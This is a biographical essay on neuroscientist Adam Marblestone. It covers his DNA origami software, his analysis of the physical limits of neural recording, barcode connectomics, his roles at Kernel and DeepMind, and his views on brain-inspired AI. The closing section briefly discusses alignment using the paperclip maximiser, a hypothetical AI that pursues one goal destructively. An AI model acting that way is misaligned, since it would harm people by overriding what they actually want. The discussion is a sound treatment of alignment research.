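# Adam Marblestone: From Harvard Biophysics to Founding Convergent Research

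## Who is Adam Marblestone, and what did he work on at Yale and Harvard?

Adam Marblestone is an American scientist who has worked mostly on tools for studying the brain and on new ways of organising research. He earned a physics degree from Yale in 2009 and a doctorate in biophysics from Harvard in 2014. According to Convergent Research's *Adam Marblestone*, he was then a research scientist at MIT, chief strategy officer of the brain-computer interface company Kernel, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and a fellow of the Federation of American Scientists and of Schmidt Futures. In 2021 he co-founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that launches other research organisations, and he has served as its chief executive.

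### Yale

At Yale, Marblestone worked on quantum information theory with the physicist Michel Devoret. In *Exponential quantum enhancement for distributed addition with local nonlinearity*, Marblestone and Devoret (2009) studied addition under deliberately awkward constraints. Many senders each hold one bit, a 0 or a 1, and a single receiver must compute the total. The senders can't talk to one another. They can only put bits onto a fixed number of shared channels, and each channel delivers only a parity, meaning whether the number of 1s that went in was odd or even. Any more complex logic has to happen at the receiver.

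Adding is hard under these rules because the top binary digit of a sum can depend on every input jointly. With 1,024 senders, that digit is 1 only if all of them hold a 1, so it is the product of all their bits. Marblestone and Devoret proved that a receiver with m ordinary channels cannot compute a function that multiplies together more than m of the senders' bits, so 1,024 senders need at least 1,024 channels. If the senders share entangled particles and send the results of measurements on them, 11 channels are enough. Marblestone and Devoret conceded that the restriction is "in a sense artificial", but it isolates what entanglement contributes.

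His other undergraduate project was closer to biology. According to TEDxBeaconStreet's *Adam Marblestone*, he interned at Harvard Medical School with William Shih and Shawn Douglas, who built tiny objects out of DNA. Their method, DNA origami, starts from one long "scaffold" strand of seven or eight thousand bases. Hundreds of short "staple" strands each bind to particular stretches of it, folding it into shape. Working out the sequence of every staple is tedious, and in a three-dimensional design a staple can cross from one double helix to the next only where their backbones come close together.

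In *Rapid prototyping of 3D DNA-origami shapes with caDNAno* (2009), Douglas, Marblestone and colleagues released free software for designing these shapes. The user picks helices on a honeycomb grid, draws the scaffold's route through them, and presses a button that fills in the staples. The user cuts the staples to between 18 and 49 bases, and the program lists the sequences to order. The team reported that this typically cut the monotonous part of the work from days or weeks to a few hours. The software didn't guarantee that a design would fold. Of seven rectangular test blocks, each with a different cross-section, only three gave a sharp band when the team sorted the products on a gel.

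Marblestone is the second of the paper's six authors. Douglas developed the first release of the program, according to *The Art of Designing DNA Nanostructures with CAD Software*. A 2026 review, *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, still ranks it as the most popular program for designing DNA origami.

Marblestone was an undergraduate at Yale, although one source is inconsistent about this. Hertz Foundation's *Adam Marblestone, PhD* lists "Harvard University" in the field for undergraduate studies, but its text describes him studying theoretical physics at Yale. Protocol Labs Research's *Adam Marblestone* lists a Yale BS in 2009, and the affiliations on the caDNAno paper by Douglas and colleagues include Yale's physics department. The Hertz page also records his 2008 Goldwater Scholarship, a US award for science undergraduates.

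### Harvard, and the problem of recording a whole brain

Marblestone received a Hertz Fellowship in 2010 to support his doctorate and joined Peng Yin's laboratory at Harvard that June. Molecular Systems Lab's *Adam Marblestone* lists Yin, Shih and the geneticist George Church as his co-advisers, while Harvard Biophysics' *Adam H. Marblestone* lists only Church as his dissertation adviser. His work moved from building with DNA to using it for other purposes, including the study of brains.

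Neurons signal with electrical pulses, called spikes, that last about two milliseconds. Neural recording means measuring this activity as it happens. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and it doesn't show their activity. Neuroscientists want both, but in 2013 they were a long way from recording a whole mammalian brain. Electrode arrays could record about 250 neurons with good timing. Microscopes could record about 100,000 in a larval zebrafish, which is transparent, but each pass took 1.25 seconds. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) covered the whole brain, but its resolution was far too coarse to pick out single cells.

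In *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*, Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013) asked what it would take to record every neuron in a mouse brain at once. The number of neurons that wired electrodes can record had doubled every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, getting from 250 neurons to the mouse's 75 million would take about 18 doublings, or well over a century. Rather than wait, Marblestone and his colleagues worked out the constraints that any recording method would have to meet. The paper's 18 authors include Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

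The first constraint is resolution. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex holds about 92,000 neurons, or one per 22-micrometre cube, and the method has to distinguish each from its neighbours. It also has to sample each neuron about 1,000 times a second, because the exact timing of spikes may carry information and the fastest neurons fire at least 500 times a second.

That sampling rate sets the flow of data. Take 100 million neurons, sample each 1,000 times a second, and spend a single bit on each sample (spike or no spike):

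10⁸ neurons × 10³ samples per second × 1 bit = 10¹¹ bits per second, or 100 gigabits per second.

The actual count of 75 million neurons gives 75 gigabits a second, which Marblestone and his coauthors rounded up to 100. One bit per sample is optimistic, because telling a spike from noise would more realistically take samples of about ten bits, 10,000 times a second. But most neurons are silent most of the time, and silence compresses well. A neuron that fires five times a second on average generates only about 45 bits of information a second, not 1,000. The first correction raises the estimate and the second lowers it, and the authors kept 100 gigabits a second as their working minimum.

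Heat is the most restrictive constraint in the rest of the analysis. Brain tissue can tolerate a rise of about 2 °C for some hours. Marblestone and colleagues balanced the heat going in against the heat that flowing blood carries away, and calculated a ceiling of about 40 milliwatts for a half-gram mouse brain, which itself uses roughly 15 milliwatts. At 100 gigabits a second, that allows 0.4 picojoules per bit. The model of blood flow is crude and probably puts the ceiling too low. The tissue also takes two or three minutes to warm up, so a short experiment could exceed the ceiling.

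Finally, the hardware should displace no more than 1% of the brain's volume. This is the least certain of the numbers, and the authors called it a first guess. The experiments they cited had displaced much less. For example, 704 electrodes in a macaque's cortex had displaced less than 0.01%.

### What stops each method

An electrode picks up the voltage of nearby spikes, which falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every 28 micrometres of distance. A neuron right beside the electrode gives a signal up to 100 times the noise, so the signal drops to the noise level at 28 × ln(100), or roughly 130 micrometres. About 130,000 electrodes with that range would cover a mouse brain. Each would pick up some 800 neurons at once, and researchers would then have to work out which neuron produced each spike, a task known as spike sorting.

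Marblestone and colleagues tested whether this is possible even in principle by treating the electrode as a noisy communication line, for which Claude Shannon's capacity theorem gives the maximum rate:

C = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power / noise power).

For the 400 more distant neurons in the group, the formula gives at most about 40 kilobits a second. Identifying all their spikes to the millisecond takes 400 kilobits a second, or about 20 with ideal compression, which barely fits. The paper sets a rough ceiling of 100 neurons per electrode, which would require 750,000 electrodes. Software at the time could separate perhaps ten neurons per electrode, which would require 7.5 million.

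Displaced tissue turns out not to be the obstacle here. Even 7.5 million wires would stay under 1% if each were about 200 nanometres in radius, and chipmakers can produce features that size. What binds electrical recording is how few neurons a single electrode can tell apart, and after that the practical matter of getting millions of wires into a living brain. (The suggestions for doing so included threading them through the capillaries, at some risk of causing a stroke.)

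Optical recording relies on indicator molecules, usually proteins, that give off light according to a neuron's activity. Visible light scatters within a few hundred micrometres of brain tissue, so a microscope outside the brain gets only a blur from the deeper cells. The usual way round this is two-photon microscopy, which sends in pulses of infrared light and excites the indicator only at a small focal spot. Any light that comes back must then have started at that spot, however much it scattered on the way out. Infrared reaches more than a millimetre down, but now the heat limit bites. Each neuron needs at least one pulse per millisecond, and a pulse carried about 0.1 nanojoules:

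10⁸ neurons × 10³ pulses per second × 10⁻¹⁰ joules = 10 watts.

That is 250 times the ceiling. Quantum dots, tiny crystals that absorb pairs of photons far more readily than proteins do, might bring the figure down to about 100 milliwatts. A hypothetical molecule that let neurons make their own infrared light would need only about 0.1 milliwatts for the whole brain.

They analysed chips implanted in the brain in a similar way. Tags like those in contactless cards used about 78 picojoules per bit, so enough of them for a whole mouse brain would draw 8 watts. Radio also couldn't get the data out. At 10 gigahertz the wavelength is about three centimetres, longer than the mouse's brain, and transmitters packed so closely can't act as separate channels. Infrared light and ultrasound might work because their wavelengths are shorter. In MRI, water molecules drift about 37 micrometres in the tenth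 of a second a measurement takes, which blurs anything the size of a cell.

Marblestone and colleagues presented these estimates as first approximations, open to debate, and they were right to be cautious about several of them. But most of the gaps are too wide for better estimates to close. If the true heat limit were three times higher, two-photon imaging with protein indicators would still exceed it about eighty-fold.

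### The molecular ticker tape

Molecular recording avoids most of these limits by having each neuron store a record of its own activity instead of transmitting the data. An enzyme called a DNA polymerase copies a DNA strand with a known sequence. If the enzyme makes more mistakes when the concentration of some ion is high, the mistakes in the copy record that concentration, and their positions along the strand show roughly when it was high. Calcium is the obvious ion to use because it floods into a neuron when the neuron fires. After the experiment, a laboratory sequences the DNA to recover the record.

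The tapes would put little physical burden on a cell. A cell that copies its genome before dividing already adds about 100,000 bases a second, so a hundred tapes running at 1,000 bases a second would add no more than ordinary growth does. Ten thousand tapes could run for five minutes before they used as much DNA as one human genome. The remaining question is how the enzyme behaves, and Marblestone's group had begun experiments on it.

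In *Measuring Cation Dependent DNA Polymerase Fidelity Landscapes by Deep Sequencing* (2012), Zamft, Marblestone and colleagues had two error-prone polymerases copy a known DNA strand in 96-well plates, with different amounts of manganese, magnesium and calcium in the wells. A five-base tag on each copy identified its well, so the team could pool the copies and sequence them together. One enzyme, Dpo4, made a good manganese sensor. Its error rate rose by about two percentage points for each extra millimole per litre, mostly through mistakes opposite a single base, T. Calcium, the ion they had hoped to detect, changed the error rate only in a few mixtures unlike the inside of a cell, and the team concluded that neither enzyme would work as a calcium sensor without modification. They also tested only steady concentrations, which are easier to measure than changing ones.

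Timing is the harder part because polymerases pause at random. Enzymes that start together drift apart, and after a while a given position on the tape no longer corresponds to a definite moment. Averaging over many tapes in the same cell helps, up to a point. In *Statistical Analysis of Molecular Signal Recording* (2013), on which Marblestone was third author, Glaser, Zamft and colleagues simulated how much this helps. With 1,000 simulated tapes and an enzyme about as fast and regular as a known natural one, they encoded the word "RECORDER" as eight ion levels over 20 minutes and recovered the levels with a median error of 1.8%. A neuroscientist could use such a recording to compare a cell's activity under about ten conditions.

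The results were much worse at a resolution of about ten milliseconds, which is needed to detect single spikes. Even with 10,000 tapes, a hypothetical enzyme combining the best properties of natural ones stayed accurate for only one to two and a half seconds. Marblestone and his colleagues found that it would have to copy about 8,000 bases a second to last a minute, while the fastest rate they considered natural was roughly 1,000. They therefore suggested adding a timing signal to the tape, for instance by using flashes of light to write time-stamps into the DNA.

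Later researchers have applied the general idea using other materials. *Scalable and multiplexed recorders of gene regulation dynamics across weeks* (2026) describes CytoTape, a fibre that grows inside the cell, with time-stamps along its length that let the researchers convert position into time. It can record the activity of genes for weeks, including *Fos*, which neurons switch on after firing. Genes respond much more slowly than neurons spike, so this record is far coarser than the millisecond record that Marblestone and his co-authors wanted from every neuron, which is much harder to obtain.

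His 2014 thesis, *Designing Scalable Biological Interfaces*, combined the recording work with designs for faster genome engineering and for building at the nanometre scale. In the abstract he credited its "roadmaps" with helping to start projects across several institutions. Roadmapping here means systematically surveying a field for the missing capabilities that hold it back, and the 2013 paper is an example. The thesis also covered connectomes that carry molecular information about each cell. DNA tapes had appealed partly because the same sequencing could, in principle, read both a neuron's activity and a molecular barcode identifying that neuron, and so recover both the recording and the wiring from one brain. At MIT he continued to work on mapping the brain's wiring.

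## What did he do at MIT and Kernel?

In 2014, the year he finished his doctorate, Marblestone joined MIT's Synthetic Neurobiology Group. Its head, Ed Boyden, had co-invented optogenetics, a way of switching chosen neurons on and off with light. In *Designing Tools for Assumption-Proof Brain Mapping*, Marblestone and Boyden (2014) asked how to build tools that would map the mechanisms neuroscientists already know about and still be useful when they discover new ones.

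Sources differ on his title. In *Kernel Acquires KRS to Build Next-Generation Neural Interfaces*, Kernel's founder, Johnson (2017), called him a postdoctoral researcher. An undated Brain Preservation Foundation interview, *Adam Marblestone on Rosetta Brains and Markers of Synapse Function*, gives his title as "research scientist and Director of Scientific Architecting". He stayed until at least February 2018, when McIntosh (2018) described him in *Faces of the Foundation* as splitting his time between MIT and Kernel.

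"Scientific architecting" is a fair description of his work at MIT. In The Bioinformatics CRO Podcast's *Episode 7 with Adam Marblestone*, recorded in December 2020, he explained that he wrote grant applications, coordinated teams and worked out strategy, mostly for new ways of mapping the brain's wiring. He said he ran no experiments there, and others in the group did the laboratory work.

### The plan in "Rosetta Brains"

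He had drafted the plan behind much of this in April 2014, while still at Harvard. *Rosetta Brains* (Marblestone, Daugharthy and colleagues, 2014) proposed mapping the connectome of a whole mouse brain with light microscopes. His co-authors included Church, Boyden and Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory.

The standard method was electron microscopy. Researchers cut the tissue into very thin slices, image the cell membranes in each, and follow every neuron from slice to slice. This is slow and error-prone. The first such map, of the worm *C. elegans*, took more than 12 years, according to Scientific American's *Sequencing the Connectome*, though the worm has only about 300 neurons. A single tracing mistake attaches everything beyond it to the wrong cell. Mistakes are easy to make because an axon (the fibre that carries a neuron's output) can be under 100 nanometres thick and run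 for a centimetre.

Zador's group had proposed a way to avoid the tracing. Each neuron would get its own molecular barcode, a distinctive RNA sequence, and would carry copies of it out along its branches. A copy found anywhere would identify the neuron it came from, however far away the cell body was. A 30-base barcode has 4³⁰, or about a billion billion, possible sequences, so 75 million neurons would hardly ever share one by chance.

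Zador's original scheme extracted the barcodes and sequenced them in bulk. Marblestone and his co-authors wanted to read them where they lay, using in situ sequencing, which Church's laboratory had recently developed. One enzyme copies each RNA molecule into DNA, and another turns that DNA into a tight ball of identical copies. In each sequencing cycle, a fluorescent tag attaches to the next base, and its colour identifies the base as A, C, G or T. A microscope photographs the sample, the tags wash away, and the next cycle begins. After 30 cycles, the sequence of colours at each spot gives its barcode. Two barcodes facing each other across a synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, would show that those two cells connect.

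The chemistry misread about 1% of bases, so a 30-base barcode would be read correctly only 0.99³⁰, or 74%, of the time. Reading each base three times and taking the majority would raise that to about 99%, but would take three times as many cycles.

Resolution was a bigger problem. Mouse brain tissue has one or two synapses per cubic micrometre, and an ordinary microscope blurs together anything closer than about 200 nanometres sideways and 500 in depth. Simulations suggested that a resolution of 100 nanometres would separate more than 90% of synapses from their neighbours. The two sides of a single synapse are only 10 to 50 nanometres apart, so Marblestone and colleagues suggested reading all the barcodes on the sending side first and those on the receiving side afterwards. Alternatively, one could read every cell's barcode in its nucleus and have a computer work out which two would produce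 the mixture of colours at a given synapse.

They then priced the job for slices 100 nanometres thick, assuming the speed of commercial sequencing machines:

42,000 slices × 8 hours per slice ≈ 40 years on one machine.

Finishing in three years would take about 13 machines at $1 million each. With slicing equipment and other costs, the total came to between $10 million and $20 million. Reading the two sides of each synapse separately would double the imaging cost to about $26 million, which alone exceeds that range, while the computational alternative would add no cost.

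The argument that light microscopy would be cheap depends largely on its lower resolution. Electron microscopists typically work at five or ten nanometres because they have to follow the thinnest fibres. A cube 100 nanometres across contains a thousand ten-nanometre cubes, so a light microscope working at 100 nanometres has about 30 times fewer points to record, even if it photographs everything 30 times. Light also leaves the tissue intact, so the same sample can go through many rounds of chemistry. The title includes "Rosetta" because Marblestone and his co-authors hoped to measure activity, behaviour, connections, developmental history and gene expression in one brain.

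All of this was, in the paper's words, "at the level of a theoretical proposal". Nobody had bred a mouse in which each neuron had its own barcode, or found a molecular tag that would deliver barcodes to every kind of synapse. Marblestone told the Brain Preservation Foundation that the Church, Zador and Boyden laboratories were developing the method experimentally and that he had "merely" written a white paper.

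### Swelling the brain

The main text of "Rosetta Brains" considered ultra-thin slicing and specialised microscopes, both difficult. Marblestone recalled on The Bioinformatics CRO Podcast that around 2014 Boyden took him into his office and described expansion microscopy, a technique that solved the problems he had identified. It enlarges the tissue instead of changing the microscope.

Marblestone described the steps in Carboncopies' talk *Optical Methods for Molecular Connectomics* (2018). Researchers first label the molecules they want to see. Each label carries a fluorescent dye and a chemical anchor. They infuse the tissue with sodium polyacrylate, a polymer that forms a gel, and the anchors bond to it. They then use an enzyme to digest much of the remaining protein, because stiff tissue would tear instead of swelling evenly. When they add low-salt water, the polymer chains repel one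 another and the gel grows to four or five times its original size in each direction, carrying the labels with it.

After fourfold expansion, a microscope that normally resolves 300 to 400 nanometres can resolve about 100 nanometres of the original tissue, which is what the barcode plan needed. In simulations based on electron microscope data, synapses were still blurred at twofold expansion and became distinct at three- or fourfold. Boyden's group later expanded the gel a second time, reaching about twentyfold and a resolution of 20 to 30 nanometres. But expanding tissue twentyfold in each direction increases its volume 8,000-fold, so a microscope would have to scan more than three litres to image a whole mouse brain.

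The finer resolution made tracing possible again, so barcodes no longer had to sit at every synapse and could instead be scattered through the cell to correct a computer's tracing mistakes. In the version Marblestone described, a neural network estimates how likely each pixel is to lie on a membrane, and a second program fills in the regions those membranes enclose. This tends to split one neuron into many fragments. If two neighbouring fragments contain different barcodes, the program keeps them separate, and a shared barcode can also link pieces of one cell that are far apart. His team was testing this on simulated images, with imaginary barcodes placed throughout a volume that Jeff Lichtman's laboratory at Harvard had already mapped by electron microscopy.

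### Who paid, and what came of it

Marblestone recalled that it took several years to get any grants because the idea seemed so crazy to people. One backer was IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The Synthetic Neurobiology Group's profile of Marblestone lists him as an investigator on the IARPA project to map a connectome by sequencing RNA barcodes in place. IARPA required the researchers to film the activity of neurons in about a cubic millimetre of brain, using a calcium-sensitive dye, and then map the wiring of the same piece.

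The grant-maker Open Philanthropy was another, recommending an unrestricted gift of $2.97 million to Boyden's group. Dario Amodei, Marblestone's co-author on the 2013 recording paper, was one of Open Philanthropy's two scientific advisers on the gift. Open Philanthropy (2018) describes a further $3 million over two years for expansion microscopy, in the hope of making wiring maps much cheaper.

In *What is the value of a scalable, accessible, molecularly annotated connectomics technology?*, Marblestone, Dudley and Boyden argued for funding such a technology. They wanted a method that many laboratories could run on microscopes they already owned, since studying disease or development takes many connectomes. They largely agreed with the common objection that a wiring diagram alone can't explain what a circuit does. Without knowing the receptors and ion channels at a connection, a neuroscientist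 can't tell whether it is strong or weak, or whether it excites or inhibits the next cell, so they wanted to map molecules along with the wiring. To test the approach, they proposed recording a circuit's activity, preserving and mapping the same tissue, building a model from the map, and checking whether the model predicts the recording. They expected the first models to fail and hoped to learn from how they failed.

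By 2018 the technique had not produced any connectome, as Marblestone said in the Carboncopies talk. He didn't know whether barcodes would reach every synapse, or whether expanded tissue would keep enough fine detail to trace neurons without them. The barcodes also relied on viruses that had to infect neurons in a living animal, so it was unclear whether they could be used in people. He thought electron microscopy remained the default for now and deserved further investment.

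By late 2020 the group had combined in situ sequencing with expansion, and had learned to stain membranes in expanded tissue much as electron microscopists do. In *Expansion Sequencing of RNA Barcoded Neurons in the Mammalian Brain*, Goodwin, Vaughan and colleagues (2022) applied the combined sequencing and expansion method to barcoded neurons and presented the result as progress towards a connectome. Marblestone was one of the 18 authors. E11 Bio (2024) has since pursued a related method that uses combinations of proteins as barcodes.

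He also kept working on neural recording, including a design that would have used light in an optical fibre to sense neural impulses. His 2013 analysis had identified inserting millions of wires into a brain as a serious obstacle to electrical recording, and a fibre that picked up many neurons along its length would need far fewer insertions. The design was still theoretical in 2018, and McIntosh reported that Marblestone regarded it more as a "straw-man" for specialists to improve on.

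### Kernel

Marblestone already had some start-up experience. He had met Charles Fracchia in Church's laboratory, and the two co-founded BioBright, which makes tools that collect data from laboratory equipment so that scientists can compare what happened in an experiment with the protocol. Fracchia ran the company, and Marblestone helped it win grants and recruit its first staff.

Kernel was a much bigger undertaking. Bryan Johnson, who had sold his payments company Braintree to PayPal for $800 million, founded it in 2016 to build brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain or send signals into it. Neurotech Reports' *Building Better Brains* (2017) reported that he had announced an investment of $100 million. Vance's *A Neuroscience Startup Uses Helmets to Measure Brain Activity* (2020) put the amount he had committed at $54 million. Kernel started with implants. Its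 first chief science officer, Ted Berger, had spent decades working on a chip meant to replace part of the hippocampus and help people with memory disorders.

In a February 2017 post, Johnson announced Marblestone as Kernel's chief strategy officer. He wanted Marblestone to find less invasive ways to get more data out of the brain. Johnson also said in the post that Kernel had agreed to buy the clinical development programme of Kendall Research Systems, an MIT spin-off that made tools for neuroscientists and had been quietly developing implants for people. Boyden, who was already on Kernel's scientific advisory board, became senior scientific adviser.

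Kernel offered Marblestone a large team with long-term money, which he had failed to find for brain mapping. He later described the job as going through everything the company could build, from deeply invasive medical devices to exotic physics for reading the brain from outside. He was applying the approach of his 2013 paper to a company's choice of product. *MIT Technology Review* named him one of its Innovators Under 35 in 2018 for this kind of work. Gent, in *Adam Marblestone, 31*, cited his analysis of the physical limits of recording and his use of it to set Kernel's technology strategy. He had not built a recording device that reached those limits.

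Implants give the clearest signals, but Johnson came to doubt that many people would have surgery to get one, and Kernel ended up building devices that measure the brain from outside the skull. In 2018, according to Kernel, its engineers began work on time-domain functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the skull to follow changes in blood oxygen. This work led to a headset called Flow. A second device, Flux, measured the brain's electromagnetic activity. When Kernel unveiled both in 2020, Johnson estimated that the first units would cost several thousand dollars each to make, while existing laboratory machines could cost more than $1 million.

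Kernel gave up detail with Flow. The device measures blood oxygen, which changes over seconds and reflects the activity of a great many neurons at once, so it can't record every neuron a thousand times a second, the target in the 2013 paper. Christof Koch of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, who tried Kernel's devices, told Vance that the revolutionary part was how quickly and cheaply they could take measurements, not that they could take them at all.

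Marblestone helped survey the options before Kernel developed its headsets, but there is no evidence that he designed either one. By his own account, he left around the time Kernel settled on a product. He told The Bioinformatics CRO Podcast that his "crazy scientific roadmapping" had become less relevant and that commercial engineering was not his strength. He didn't say when he left, and his published biographies don't give a date. The host of the Carboncopies talk, published in October 2018, still introduced him as Kernel's chief strategy officer. His next job was at DeepMind, where he wanted to study what brain circuits might be computing.

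## What has he argued about the brain and AI?

Marblestone's later views about AI build on a theory of the brain he published while still at MIT. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) asked whether the brain learns the same way an artificial neural network does. Greg Wayne worked at Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, and Konrad Kording was a neuroscientist in Chicago.

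An artificial neural network is a set of simple units, usually arranged in layers, joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. To train a network, a programmer chooses a cost function, the quantity the network will learn to minimise. For a network that labels photographs, this might be its rate of mistakes. A training program shows the network examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the cost, so the programmer doesn't have to work out how to recognise a dog, for example.

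The paper's first hypothesis is that the brain optimises cost functions too. Marblestone and his co-authors argued specifically that the brain can work out how much each neuron contributed to a result, even when many layers of neurons lie in between, and that evolution has shaped which cost functions the brain uses. They chose this narrower version because the loose claim is almost empty, since physicists can describe even a planet's orbit as minimising something.

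Their second hypothesis is that there are many cost functions, which differ between brain areas and change as the brain develops. One area might reduce errors in movement while another reduces surprise at what the eyes see. A baby's visual system might start with simple contrasts and move on to faces. Their reason is that a child gets plenty to look at but few labelled examples. Even a powerful general-purpose learner would not necessarily learn what a human needs to know, in the order a human needs it. A well-timed series of cost functions could ensure that it does. It may also be much easier for genes to specify a cost function from which the brain quickly learns a solution than to specify the solution itself.

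The third hypothesis is that this learning takes place inside an architecture that already suits the problem, so the brain has less to learn. For example, the thalamus seems to route information between other brain areas, and the cerebellum uses errors in movement to update a model of the body.

### How a crude signal can train a better one

The paper's best example is learning to recognise hands, which babies see constantly but nobody labels for them. Shimon Ullman and colleagues showed in 2012 how a computer could do this without labels. They gave it a simple built-in rule that picks out moments when one moving thing appears to set another in motion. The mover is usually a hand, so the computer can use these moments as training examples to learn what hands look like. It can then recognise a hand that is still, which the built-in rule can't detect because it relies on motion.

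The computer can also learn where hands usually are relative to the rest of the body. Faces tend to point towards hands, so the hand detector can help train a detector for where someone is looking.

A crude detector can train one better than itself because the detectors use different cues (motion, appearance and the position of the body), and each can improve the others. Marblestone and colleagues called the built-in signals "bootstrap cost functions". They thought genes could plausibly specify these signals, since a frog's retina contains a circuit that works as a bug detector, and newborn babies prefer to look at patterns with the rough layout of a face. Researchers were still studying whether real infants learn about hands in Ullman's way.

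### Can a brain assign credit?

The main objection is to the first hypothesis. The credit assignment problem is how to determine which of a network's connections to change, and by how much, when the network makes a mistake.

One way to train a neural network is to change a single weight, see whether the error falls, and then move on to the next. A network with a billion weights would need a billion trials to adjust each of them once. Changing all the weights together avoids this, but then the effect of any one weight is lost among the effects of the others. Deep learning relies on a much faster method called backpropagation, which starts from the error at the output and calculates backwards, layer by layer, how much each weight contributed. This calculation uses the strengths of connections further along the network, and a real neuron has no obvious way to get that information. Many scientists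 had long thought backpropagation biologically implausible.

Marblestone and colleagues replied that a brain could get most of the benefit of backpropagation by approximating it. In one scheme, feedback alignment, errors travel back through connections with fixed random strengths. The forward connections gradually adapt until this random feedback carries useful information. Under certain conditions, networks trained this way did nearly as well on a variety of tasks as networks trained with backpropagation. In another scheme, due to Randall O'Reilly, the network first produces its own answer, and then something forces the output neurons to show the right one. Activity in the other layers drifts to a new stable state. Each connection changes according to the difference between its activity early and late in that drift, so it needs only local information.

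This is a good answer to the claim that such learning is impossible in the brain, but it doesn't show that brains use any of these schemes. The paper called the theories preliminary and acknowledged that they still couldn't easily account for sequences of events over time or for neurons communicating in spikes. It also proposed tests. For example, if a circuit minimises a cost function, it should return to a minimum after an experimenter disturbs its connections.

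### DeepMind

Marblestone later joined DeepMind's neuroscience team. His biographies don't give his start or end dates, but he was there by February 2020, when *Product Kanerva Machines* (Marblestone, Wu and Wayne, 2020) described a new kind of memory for neural networks.

The usual memory at the time was a set of separate slots, which can waste space by storing the same thing several times. Yan Wu and others had already designed an alternative, the Kanerva Machine, which spreads every item across one shared table and compresses as it stores. But finding the right mixture of columns for reading an item takes time proportional to the cube of the number of columns, so doubling the columns makes this step eight times slower. Marblestone, Wu and Wayne divided the table among several smaller machines that work in parallel, and trained a small network to decide how much to use each one. With m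 columns and k machines, the time for that step falls, in theory, from m³ to (m/k)³. Overheads reduce this saving, but the researchers still measured a large gain from using two machines once the table had more than 500 columns.

The division also changed what the memory learned. In one test they stored 45 images, each combining a red, a green and a blue handwritten digit, and then had the memory fill in the green digit from the other two. Two machines of 30 columns each did better than a single machine of 60. Without any instruction to do so, the system also came to select between the machines mainly by which digit was red. When they stored pictures of two simple shapes in four machines, each machine tended to reconstruct one shape.

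This fits the 2016 idea that the right structure makes learning easier, though it was shown only on toy images. A simpler competing design, *Kanerva++* (2021), dropped the probabilistic treatment of memory and reported better performance and faster training.

### Why people learn from so little

By the end of 2025, the leading AI systems were large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly by predicting the next word or fragment of a text. In an interview that December, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Dwarkesh Patel asked why people can do so much after seeing far less data than these models do.

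Marblestone said he didn't claim to know, but his "personal hunch" was that AI researchers have neglected cost functions. They like mathematically simple ones, such as the error in predicting the next word, whereas evolution may have produced something more like a long computer program, with cost functions that differ between brain areas and switch on at different ages. This is the second hypothesis from 2016.

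He was more tentative about what the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, does with those signals. One possibility he raised is that any area of cortex can learn to predict any part of its input from any other part, while a language model natively predicts only what comes next. When Patel asked whether engineers could get the same flexibility just by training a model to predict more kinds of missing input, Marblestone said that might well be the way to do it.

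The evidence is firmer on dopamine. Dopamine neurons appear to signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got, which helps it learn which actions improve its long-run prospects. Marblestone pointed out that neuroscientists have a good deal of evidence for this. When a language model solves a maths problem in training, the usual method strengthens every step of the attempt, useful or not. He called this "a really dumb form" of learning from reward, while marvelling that it works so well.

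### Rewards for things evolution never saw

A reward function is the rule that scores outcomes as good or bad for a learning agent. Evolution could plausibly build in a reward for sugar. Marblestone's harder example is the dread of being embarrassed in front of a famous scientist on a podcast. It's less clear how genes could produce that, since podcasts played no part in human evolution. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever had told Patel that he knew of no good theory of how evolution encodes such high-level desires.

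Marblestone thought Steven Byrnes had essentially found the answer. Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and learns from scratch during life. The steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a review that Marblestone co-authored, cites Byrnes's estimate that about 96% of the brain learns from scratch. In part 3 of *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Byrnes argues that a squirrel's cortex learns to do squirrel things and a human's learns to do human things mainly because the two get different steering, even if their learning algorithms are roughly alike.

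Marblestone explained the mechanism with a spider. The steering subsystem has its own crude senses, including a visual area called the superior colliculus. It might contain an innate rule to flinch when something small and dark rushes towards the body. This rule includes no general concept of a spider. But part of the learning subsystem, perhaps in the amygdala, constantly practises predicting the flinch a moment before it happens. Its inputs come from the cortex, which has learned a rich model of the world, including the word "spider". Soon the predictor responds to someone saying "there's a spider on your back", though no innate rule covers that sentence. The steering subsystem can then use the predictor's output in its own rewards. In the same way, a few innate clues to friendliness or status could become linked to people and institutions that aren't specified in the genes.

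If this is right, it also helps with the old puzzle of how a genome too small to list the brain's trillions of connections can still build a brain. The human genome has about three billion letters, or 750 megabytes at two bits a letter (Patel's figure was three gigabytes), and only part of that concerns the brain. That part would have room for a general learning algorithm and a long list of rules like the one about spiders.

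Marblestone cited surveys of cell types as evidence. They found far more varied and specialised cells in the regions that Byrnes assigns to steering than in the cortex. To wire a circuit without learning, neurons must recognise the right partners by their molecules, so many innate circuits should require many cell types. The surveys suggest that genes specify more of the structure in the steering regions, but they don't show what the circuits compute or that the circuits generate rewards as Byrnes describes. Marblestone called the theory "very speculative" and said it was hard to name the next experiment that would test it.

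### What it means for alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want. The standard cautionary tale is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that converts the world into paperclips because making them is its only goal. When Patel asked how different other intelligences might be from ours, Marblestone used this example to ask whether an AI could become clever enough to be dangerous without a richer set of drives.

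He thought it probably could. He said he was "channelling" Byrnes, who worries that an AI needs far fewer innate drives to be intelligent than to have human-like social instincts. Some curiosity might be enough for intelligence, and a system that starts out as a language model might need even less. On this view, the main reason to study the steering subsystem is to learn where kindness and shame come from, so that engineers can build something similar. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* gives Byrnes's core thesis, which is that brain-like AI will have explicit reward functions whose design will be critical for alignment.

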